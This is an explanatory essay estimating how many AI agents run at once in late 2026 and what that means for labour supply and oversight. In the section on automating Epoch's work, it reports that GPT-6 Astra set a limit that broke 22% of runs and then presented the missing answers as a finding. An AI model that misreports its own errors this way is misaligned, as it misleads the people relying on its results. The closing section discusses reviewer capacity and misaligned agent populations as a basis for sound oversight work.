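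These differences are much less reliable as a test. Vercellino and colleagues didn't try to identify unknown workloads, and they took the daily inference pattern from Microsoft's usage records rather than from a data centre's power meter. Their simulated training site also had a daily cycle, because researchers submitted more jobs during the day, and power use at both sites varied less as they filled up. Power level isn't a dependable clue either. An earlier study they cite found that training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power and inference within about 21%, the opposite order from the simulated peaks.

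Agents make it harder to distinguish inference from training by electricity use. If they work through the night, they smooth out the daily cycle that would otherwise identify inference. Companies also train agents by having them attempt practice tasks, so part of a training run consists of inference. Separately, a meter that records only 15-minute averages would miss the rapid fluctuations that suggest training.

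Luo and colleagues could see in their power readings when a single agent was working, because the two chips drew about 800 watts while the model ran and 150 while it waited for tools. In a commercial data centre, other sessions would use the chips during those waits. *AgentStop* (2026) recorded a similar pattern from a coding agent on a laptop, where power spiked as the model read its input. Someone measuring the laptop can easily detect such an agent, but its power use doesn't appear in any data centre's readings.

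### A ceiling and a trend

Electricity is most useful for ruling out numbers that are too high. The forecast of at least 50 billion agents in 2026, for example, can't refer to agents like those in AA-AgentPerf all running at once. At 16 watts each, their chips alone would need about 800 gigawatts. Bahi cites a projection that all the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours this year, which is an average of 64.5 gigawatts for all kinds of computing combined.

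Changes in a company's power capacity also help estimate how many chips it has added, particularly when the company reports them itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's disclosed capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing a few months for installation. In its hypothetical example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000. A company adding 100 megawatts would then use 60 megawatts for H100s and 40 for A100s, which is enough for 40,000 of each.

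The number of agents those chips can run may grow much faster than their power use. A company that replaced H200s with GB300s could run 24 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on the same amount of electricity. Switching to larger models or longer sessions could instead reduce the number of agents even as electricity use rises.

Small groups of agents are especially hard to find from electricity use. Running 100,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents would take 4,700 GB300s. At 940 watts per chip, a building with that many would use about 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that its searches may miss even much larger sites.

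## What the three methods give for late 2026

About 5 million AI agents are probably running at any given moment in early December 2026, averaged over whole days and weeks. The true number could easily be as low as 1 million or as high as 20 million. Nobody has published such a figure, so this one is an original calculation from token totals. Two capacity estimates, one from chips and one from electricity, provide upper limits to check it against. Several of the inputs are guesses.

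### A ceiling from chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 million and 16 million of these were probably in operation, depending on whether a chip takes two quarters or one to go from sale to use. The total sold had roughly tripled during the year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, companies will sell about 33 million more in 2026, for a total of 53 million. With a one-quarter delay, about 40 million are in operation now.

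Sales of Google's chips fit this total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. That is a little over a fifth of the about 9 million that the growth rate implies for all companies, which is close to Google's share of the world's stock at the end of 2025, about a quarter.

Epoch AI estimated in September that five leading developers had a total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025: 1.7 million at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. That was 38% to 51% of the chips in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI alone had 22% to 30%. In May, Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple again in 2026. If it did, those two companies now have almost 12 million H100-equivalents,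 or 29% of the world's total, up from about a fifth.

GB300-equivalents are a better unit than H100-equivalents for counting agents. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 40 million H100-equivalents would be 16 million GB300s if every chip handled long sessions as well as a GB300, but many are much worse. Li and Bye's memory forecast implies a supply of about 33 million GB300-equivalents from 2025 through 2027. With growth of 2.5 times a year, about 12 million of those will exist by the end of 2026, and about 9 million would be in operation now.

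The central value is therefore 9 million, and the true value is probably within a factor of 1.8 of that, between 5 million and 16 million.

The next input is the share of chips that serve language models to users. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Elsewhere, many chips run other things, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. A reasonable guess for the world is 40%, uncertain by a factor of 2. The low end, 20%, is close to an example in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. The example company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% for research to make its models more capable.

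The last input is the number of agents per chip, which is one to five for frontier models and 57.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an eighth of the chips ran models like DeepSeek's and each of the rest served three frontier agents, the average would be about 10 agents per chip. Nobody knows the real mixture, so the uncertainty factor is 5.

9 million chips × 0.4 × 10 agents per chip = 36 million agents

### A ceiling from electricity

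The world's data centres will use an average of about 64.5 gigawatts this year, according to the projection cited by Bahi. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an estimate from early 2026, attributes 50% to 60% of data centres' power to AI. The low end of that range gives about 32 gigawatts for AI.

Estimates based on chip counts fall on either side of this. In January, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's finding that the chips sold by then, about 15 million H100-equivalents, needed more than 10 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 40 million H100-equivalents would need at least 27 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later figure of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt gives 42 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. That is probably too high for actual use, because newer chips are more efficient and equipment rarely runs at its peak. An uncertainty factor of 1.5 covers all three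 figures.

About 45% of a building's power reaches the AI chips, and this figure is uncertain by only a factor of 1.1. The share for inference is again 40%.

At 10 agents per chip and 940 watts per chip, a gigawatt of GB300s can run about 10.6 million agents. A gigawatt of older chips can run roughly a 24th as many, or 440,000. If each group uses half the power, the average is 5.5 million agents per gigawatt. The uncertainty factor is 6, slightly more than for agents per chip, because the split between old and new chips is also a guess.

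32 gigawatts × 0.45 × 0.4 × 5.5 million agents per gigawatt = 32 million agents

### An activity estimate from tokens

Exponential View estimated about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers, and Epoch AI reports that this total was growing about tenfold a year. If the estimate describes the first quarter of 2026, the total would now be about 30 billion tokens a second. The starting figure is an outsider's estimate and growth may have changed since, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 3.

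Agents account for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter, but the world total includes many uses that OpenRouter hardly handles, such as the summaries above Google's search results. Quilici and colleagues, though, write that agentic work now dominates the traffic of commercial inference services. Half seems a fair guess for agents' share of all tokens, with an uncertainty factor of 1.5. About 1% of agents' tokens are output, with an uncertainty factor of 2. Agents would then be writing 150 million tokens a second, or 13 trillion a day. An open session averages perhaps 30 output tokens a second, counting the time it spends waiting, with an uncertainty factor of 1.5.

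30 billion tokens × 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 30 tokens per agent = 5 million agents

OpenRouter's 30,000 to 130,000 agents would be 0.6% to 2.6% of that total, which is consistent with the company's estimate that it handled roughly 1% of global inference.

Spending offers another rough check. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $4.5 million an hour. If half paid for inference, and an agent-hour on a frontier model costs $0.50 to $2.65, Anthropic could have run between 850,000 and 4.5 million agents at once. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for the year would pay for 1.1 million to 5.7 million on the same assumptions. Both ranges are somewhat high, because the cost per agent-hour leaves out the cloud companies' profit and chatbots use some of the same chips. Even so, 5 million agents worldwide looks affordable.

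The estimate leaves out agents that attempt practice tasks while a company trains a model. These agents count as running, though nobody uses their work. If a tenth of the world's 9 million chips ran them, at two to ten agents per chip, they would add between 2 million and 9 million agents, which could more than double the count.

The token totals may also omit AI companies' internal use of agents. Epoch AI found in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month.

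### How the errors combine

Each of these estimates is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result. Adding and subtracting errors doesn't work well here. If an input could be three times too low or too high, writing its error as "plus or minus 200%" would allow negative numbers of agents.

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. Tripling a number moves it up by ln 3, or 1.10, and dividing it by three moves it down by the same amount. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined uncertainty factor is

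*F* = exp(√((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …))

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the uncertainty factors of the inputs.

Suppose an analyst multiplies four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three, and gets 10 million agents. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Combining them on a log scale gives √(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 ln 3, which is a factor of 3² = 9, so the range is 1.1 million to 90 million. Multiplying the four factors would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and a range of 123,000 to 810 million, but all four inputs are very unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

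Epoch AI does much the same thing by computer for its estimates of developers' chips. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

Applied to the three estimates, the formula gives these combined factors:

- Chips: exp(√(0.59² + 0.69² + 1.61²)) = 6.4
- Electricity: exp(√(0.41² + 0.10² + 0.69² + 1.79²)) = 7.1
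- Tokens: exp(√(1.10² + 0.41² + 0.69² + 0.41²)) = 4.1

Dividing each central estimate by its factor gives the low case, and multiplying gives the high case.

| Estimate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from chips | 5.6 million | 36 million | 230 million |
| Ceiling from electricity | 4.5 million | 32 million | 230 million |
| Activity from tokens | 1.2 million | 5 million | 21 million |

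The token estimate has the narrowest range partly because it doesn't require knowing which models the agents use or how many fit on a chip.

### Inputs that the methods share

The two ceilings differ by only about 10%, mostly because both assume 40% for inference and an average of 10 agents per GB300. If the true average were 2, both ceilings would fall by a factor of five and still agree. Their agreement therefore tests only whether the number of chips is consistent with the amount of electricity. The two shared inputs account for about 90% of the uncertainty in the chip ceiling, measured by squared logarithms.

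*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* has this problem too. It estimates the number of AI workers by three "independent methods", which give 8 million from revenue, 6.8 million from chips and 15.4 million from electricity. The chip method assumes that an eight-chip server supports 15 workers, and the electricity method assumes that each worker uses 650 watts. Together, these figures imply 9.75 kilowatts per server, close to the 10.2 kilowatts implied by Epoch AI's figures. The two methods therefore seem to use the same assumption about how much text a server can produce.

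The revenue and chip figures also count different things. The revenue method counts workers who each work 160 hours a month, whereas the chip method counts agents that can run at the same time. Spreading the 8 million workers' hours over all 730 hours in a month gives about 1.8 million concurrent agents, a little over a quarter of the chip method's figure.

Two methods provide better evidence when their main inputs come from different sources. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, based on the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed. An estimate based on reported cloud spending and rental prices gave 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's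 estimate for Anthropic also uses the mix of Nvidia chips from its OpenAI model, so an error in that mix would affect both estimates.

The token estimate is more independent of the ceilings, but not completely, because a higher writing speed per agent lowers both.

### Spare capacity or a shortage

The chip ceiling is about seven times the activity estimate. Taken literally, this would mean that six of every seven agents the world could run aren't running, which is hard to reconcile with the signs of a shortage. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas during busy hours. Epoch AI also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

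Two deductions explain much of the gap. Chatbots, search summaries and other services also run on inference chips, so suppose agents get half the chips. Companies also need enough chips for the busiest hours, so suppose capacity has to be twice average use.

36 million × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9 million agents

That is less than twice the activity estimate, well within the uncertainty.

If agents mostly use frontier models, there may be no gap. At 2.2 agents per chip, near the middle of the frontier range on a logarithmic scale, the same chips would support 7.9 million agents before the deductions and about 2 million after them. Five million is between the two, which is consistent with companies struggling to find chips at busy times and leaving many idle at night. A figure near the top of the token range would be harder to reconcile with the shortage, unless most agents use cheap models.

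### How outside estimates have gone wrong

Anthropic recently said that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

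An outsider couldn't have worked this out from the size of Anthropic's chip fleet. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Running at 35% of their rated speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 hours. An analyst who guessed that Anthropic used half the fleet for 90 days would get 3.2 × 10^27 operations. That would be at least 32 times too many, even if the chip count were accurate, because the guesses about the share of chips used and the length of the run would be wrong. Developers also use a lot of computing for experiments. Epoch AI found that experiments took up more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than final training runs did.

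The ceilings for agents could be wrong in the same way, since outsiders know how many chips there are much better than they know how companies use them. This is a good reason to trust the token estimate more. Kaplan's disclosure makes it less likely that companies use all their capacity, but smaller training runs could also mean smaller models. A chip can serve more agents with a smaller model, so the capacity itself may be larger than outsiders think.

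### Disclosures that would narrow the range

The most useful disclosure would be the total hours that agents run each day. Dividing that total by 24 gives the average number running at once, with no assumptions about tokens, speed or chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have most of the market, so their totals would probably reduce the uncertainty for agents on commercial services from a factor of four to a few tens of percent. They would also need to report their own staff's agents separately.

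The most useful disclosure for the ceilings would be how many chip-hours each kind of work takes and how many tokens it produces. Knowing the exact average number of agents per chip would reduce the chip ceiling's uncertainty factor from 6.4 to 2.5, while knowing the exact number of chips would reduce it only to 5.8.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a first snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. The full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal would go further by having companies log the chip-hours, chip type, model and user for every workload, along with token counts for inference. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error in the published totals to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

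## From a number of agents to an amount of labour

To compare AI agents with people, forecasters convert them into human-equivalent workers. One such worker is the amount of AI activity that matches a full-time person's output on tasks the AI can do. Counting each agent as one worker would be inaccurate because an agent can work through the night and writes much faster than a person thinks, but may also spend hours on a result that nobody uses. Depending on the conversion, 5 million running agents are equivalent to between 2 million and 76 million workers.

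### Converting by hours

The simplest conversion treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 million to 171 million frontier agents could run on chips made from 2025 through 2027, based on memory shipments and the cost of an agent-hour. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees.

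The estimate depends heavily on the model. Stewart estimates 30 million to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, enough to fill 126 million to 252 million schedules. The 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill 8 billion schedules, about one for every person alive. Li and Bye compare these hours with those worked by the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, which about 24 million agents running nonstop could match.

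Most real agents stop and start, but the conversion still works if the count is an average over whole weeks. An average of 5 million agents gives 840 million agent-hours a week, or 21 million schedules. If a company's agents peak at 3,000 in office hours but average 1,000 over the week, they provide 4,200 schedules; using the peak count would overstate this as 12,600.

Hours are a poor measure of work, though. If an AI company doubled the speed of its chips, its agents could finish the same jobs in about half the time, and a forecaster counting hours would conclude that the labour supply had fallen.

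### Converting by tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure how much work AI was doing. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models generated in a day and divided that by the number a person "processes" in a working day of reading, thinking and writing.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI generated a day in two ways. First, it estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day at realistic efficiency. If GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, those chips could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it worked from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter as much for the API brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

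Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that is 182,000 words, or around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That result is right only if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore tried a second conversion, based on software tasks from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR records how long its tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so matching an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

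Epoch AI combined the two exchange rates to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

Epoch AI compared this estimate of 7 million workers with the 100,000 or so it got for OpenAI from the computing power of the human brain. It describes the brain-based figure as about 500 times smaller, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. Much of the 70-fold gap comes from working hours, because the brain calculation assumes that each brain runs all day, while the token calculation assumes an eight-hour shift. With eight-hour shifts, the same computing power would supply about 350,000 workers, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

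### What has changed since 2025

The figure of 7 million is now out of date. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li, and GPT-5 has had several successors that can do work it could not. The mix of activity has changed too. By the usage route, about four fifths of OpenAI's tokens in 2025 came from ChatGPT messages, so the 7 million "workers" mostly represented ChatGPT answering questions.

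Prices have fallen as well. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging job cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did. Stewart cites research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If debugging followed the same trend, the $1 to $10 job would have cost between 8 and 77 cents a year later.

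Epoch AI's two exchange rates can still convert the number of agents running now into an amount of labour. An agent that averages 30 output tokens a second writes 18 million tokens in a week. The first rate is based on the speed of human thought, and it equates a person's five-day week to 1.2 million tokens. The second is based on the tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks, and by that rate matching the same week of work would take 4 million to 40 million.

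| Basis of the conversion | Workers per nonstop agent | Workers for 5 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4.2 | 21 million |
| Tokens, at a person's thinking speed | 15 | 76 million |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks | 0.5–4.5 | 2.3–23 million |

The range based on METR's tasks is the most believable because it compares finished work with finished work. But newer models may use more or fewer tokens for the same task, and a week-long job may not use 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one.

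The two token conversions use only the total output, about 13 trillion tokens a day, so each would give the same number of workers whether 1 million fast agents or 20 million slow ones produced it. A labour forecaster who knows the total output doesn't need to know the number of agents.

### Whether agents add to the supply of labour

Forecasters want these numbers because AI labour could speed up economic growth. Companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If a shortage of labour limits growth, and AI can do people's work, the economy could grow many times faster than it does now. *Counting AGIs* imagines 100 million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, and compares their effect to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

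The argument assumes that agents' hours are added to people's hours, that agents can do the work people now do, that customers will pay for it, and that very large numbers of agents can work at once without interfering with each other. Evidence from 2026 is relevant to all four assumptions.

Agents seem to free up people's time, but by much less than the hours they run. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, which asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task, and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

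Some of those tasks may have taken longer because workers with help did them more thoroughly. But workers also have to explain what they want, wait, and check the result, so an agent could run for three hours and save its user 20 minutes. The net addition to labour is the time people save, plus the value of work they would never have done without AI.

Official figures are similar in kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that about a third of people who used AI at work said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks. That is a useful weekly gain for one person, but it's tiny next to the 168 hours that a nonstop agent runs in a week.

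### How much of people's work agents can do

Researchers at Epoch AI have repeatedly tried to get AI agents to do their jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks that Anson Ho gave agents in February 2026: rebuilding an interactive website for a complicated economic model, writing an article from survey data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to the organization's website and newsletter. The agents failed at all three. The website worked but gave wrong predictions. About forty comments over two rounds fixed some of the problems in the survey article, but new ones appeared. One agent copied the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. Ho thought an agent had at most a 10% chance of completing any given task by the end of 2026.

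Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on work such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That still counts as failure, because a manager would have sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

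Newer models have not yet passed either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees.

Agents scored even lower on the Remote Labor Index, a test built on paid freelance projects. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the best result was still under 5% in mid-2026. Those results predate the latest models, which may do considerably better.

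Agents may still replace some human work. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data (7.1% of respondents), followed by reading work documents (5.7%). Epoch AI's staff now partly automate making basic charts, and they have stopped testing models on this task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

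Workers in the survey used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, whereas none of the outputs in the tests were accepted. This is probably because workers mostly give AI tasks it handles well, while Epoch AI chose tasks its staff do regularly, including ones that call for judgment. A labour forecast has to cover both kinds of task.

Handing over a task is also different from handing over a job. In Ho's example, if AI becomes better than people at writing podcast questions in advance, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

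Simple arithmetic shows why that matters for counting. Suppose agents can do a share *p* of the hours in a job, and do them free and instantly. People then spend all their time on the rest, so output per person rises by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 30%, a team can gain at most 43%, however many agents it has. Beyond a certain point, a better model that raises *p* adds far more labour than another million agents do.

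### Who would pay for so many agents

Customers have so far used most of the agents on offer. Chip rental prices rose in the first half of 2026, which would not have happened if capacity were idle everywhere. It is unclear whether customers will also use the agents that future hardware can run.

Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the chips serve paying customers, which at current API prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Stewart reports annualized revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI as of October. Li and Bye calculate that if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for only 4% to 8% of the hardware's total capacity.

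Dividing the implied revenue by the hours that a fifth of the agents would run gives roughly $9 to $90 per agent-hour. At the top of that range, an agent costs as much as a software engineer. A company might pay that much, but only if the model finishes the job and nobody has to redo its work.

Duane McMullen, a reader, pointed out in a comment on Li and Bye's summary that today's prices are a weak basis for this calculation. Five more quarters of 47% declines would cut the price of today's performance about 24-fold. The same agents would then bring in only $110 billion to $220 billion, not much more than Anthropic and OpenAI already earn. Many customers will move to better models and keep paying high prices, so revenue would probably be somewhere between that range and the estimate at today's prices. It could therefore fall far short of $2.6 trillion even if every agent had work to do.

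People also find new uses for agents as they get cheaper. When an hour of debugging costs 50 cents, a programmer can have an agent check every change she makes, which no employer would have paid a person to do. This adds to demand for agents but displaces hardly any labour. A forecaster who converted those agents into an equivalent number of workers and subtracted that number from employment would overestimate job losses.

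Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to avoid a glut of agents. If there is a glut, estimates of labour based on hardware capacity will be much too high.

### How well agents work in parallel

Many kinds of work can expand without limit. A company with twice as many customer emails can use twice as many agents, since each email can be answered separately. Research is different, because a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing.

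Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that most models of AI-driven growth ignore this. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still assume that with enough researchers progress can be as fast as anyone likes. Trammell asks readers to imagine a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some steps have to wait for others. He proposes that at any moment

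effective research = min(research effort available, research effort that can usefully run at once)

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and putting it back together. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but by less, or it may settle at a higher but steady rate.

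Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and experiment logs without any training. He therefore thinks automation could bring one large, but not unlimited, jump in how many researchers can work together. But instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

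He also proposed having larger and larger groups of agents work on one problem for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). They gave agents 12 difficult tasks, including speeding up chip software and writing computer-checked proofs. Each agent had 12 hours and could score its own attempts. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

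When 100 agents worked separately and the researchers kept the best result, most of the benefit came early. The first 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that 100 did, depending on the task. Statistics explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts, when *N* is large, is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 50 attempts to 100 doubles the agent-hours but raises the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

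Letting agents work together helped, but only up to a certain team size. On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents that shared notes on a forum. Scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than one team of 100, partly because members of a large team copied each other until they all used the same approach.

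Organization mattered more than numbers on some tasks. When agents formalized a mathematical proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 55 with the same number of agent-hours. On a machine-learning task, running an agent for twelve hours instead of six raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas having two agents work together for six hours, which also took twelve agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points.

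Wang and colleagues found that teams in which one agent assigned the work and the others reported only to it did worse than separate agents on all three tasks for which they report results. They left out a fourth task because its scoring program often crashed. Coding agents with subagents have a similar structure, so counting every subagent as a full worker could overstate the amount of labour. The result may not apply to stronger models or to jobs that divide neatly into parts.

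These experiments are small, with only one to five runs at each size for the largest teams. The forum's index also showed agents in those teams only the newest and unread posts, which may have held them back. The tasks had automatic scoring, and without it someone would have to pick the best of 100 results. Still, the experiments give a rough way to correct for discarded attempts. If 100 agents try the same task, they fill 420 full-time schedules while they run, but they produce one result, somewhat better than a single agent's. The roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI put on the Navier–Stokes problem would fill about 42,000 schedules, but nobody would expect them to match 42,000 mathematicians.

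A forecaster should therefore separate agents doing independent jobs, whose labour adds up, from agents working on the same problem, whose labour mostly does not. No published count of agents makes this distinction.

### What a labour statistician could collect

Total agent-hours would be the easiest measure to collect, because AI companies could calculate them from their logs. The total contains the same information as an average headcount and has the same flaws.

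Completed work is much closer to what economists mean by output. A statistical office could draw a random sample of finished agent sessions, check whether the user kept the result, and ask experienced workers how long the job would have taken them. Adding up the human hours for accepted results would give the number of human-equivalent workers without any assumptions about tokens. The office would have to pay people to judge the sample, and companies would have to let it see their customers' work, so it would probably need volunteers. People are also bad at estimating how long a job would take them, a problem that METR's recorded times avoid.

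Spending is already in companies' accounts, and a statistical office could collect it with an ordinary business survey. But AI prices fall fast. If the cost of a given level of performance drops 13-fold in a year, a company that spends the same amount in both years could get 13 times as much work in the second. Statisticians have long adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, and they would need a similar index for AI. Roodman and Emberson's measure is a start, but it covers mathematics, science and games rather than office work.

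Accepted work, weighted by the human time it replaces, is the closest measure of the amount of labour. Spending could indicate how that amount changes between samples.

US government offices have begun to collect data on AI at work, but what they have published so far is mainly about people and occupations. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the federal data relevant to AI's spread through workplaces. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Measures of exposure usually describe how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, and give little information about how much work AI is doing. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that two senators, one from each party, were pressing for better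 figures.

The Census Bureau's household survey comes nearest to measuring use. It asks workers every two months whether they use AI for 11 kinds of task. Searching for information was the most common answer, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32% each. But the question's examples of AI include voice recognition, so a worker who dictates her emails could count as a user. The survey would also miss an agent that runs overnight on a company's servers with no employee watching it.

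## Whether the number of agents tells overseers about risk

A regulator or a company's safety team might want to count agents because more of them could do more harm. If every agent has the same small chance of deleting a customer's files, twice as many agents will, on average, delete twice as many files. But agents differ enormously in what they can do, and a million that summarize reports may be less dangerous than one that can move money.

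The number may still matter for four main reasons. People may not be able to review everything that many agents do, instances of one model share its faults, agents may behave worse in groups, and a large enough population of misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals that nobody intended) might be able to grow by itself.

### How many reviewers the agents would need

Suppose an average of *N* agents are running, each takes *a* actions an hour, people check a share *c* of the actions, and each check takes *t* hours. The number of full-time reviewers needed is

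*R* = 4.2 × *N* × *a* × *c* × *t*

In SemiAnalysis' coding sessions a median turn lasts about 17 seconds, which is roughly 200 actions an hour. If a company runs 100,000 such agents nonstop and a check takes half a minute, it needs 7,000 reviewers to check 1% of the actions. This again multiplies by 4.2, because each reviewer works only 40 of the week's 168 hours. Checking all the actions would take 700,000 reviewers, or seven per agent. For the 5 million or so agents now running worldwide, checking 1% would take 350,000 reviewers.

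A random 1% sample would also miss 99% of the bad actions, so it makes more sense to check the actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million actions by agents on its API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing only those actions would take 5,600 people for 100,000 agents. However, Claude did the classifying, and the data are from late 2025 and early 2026, when people trusted agents with less.

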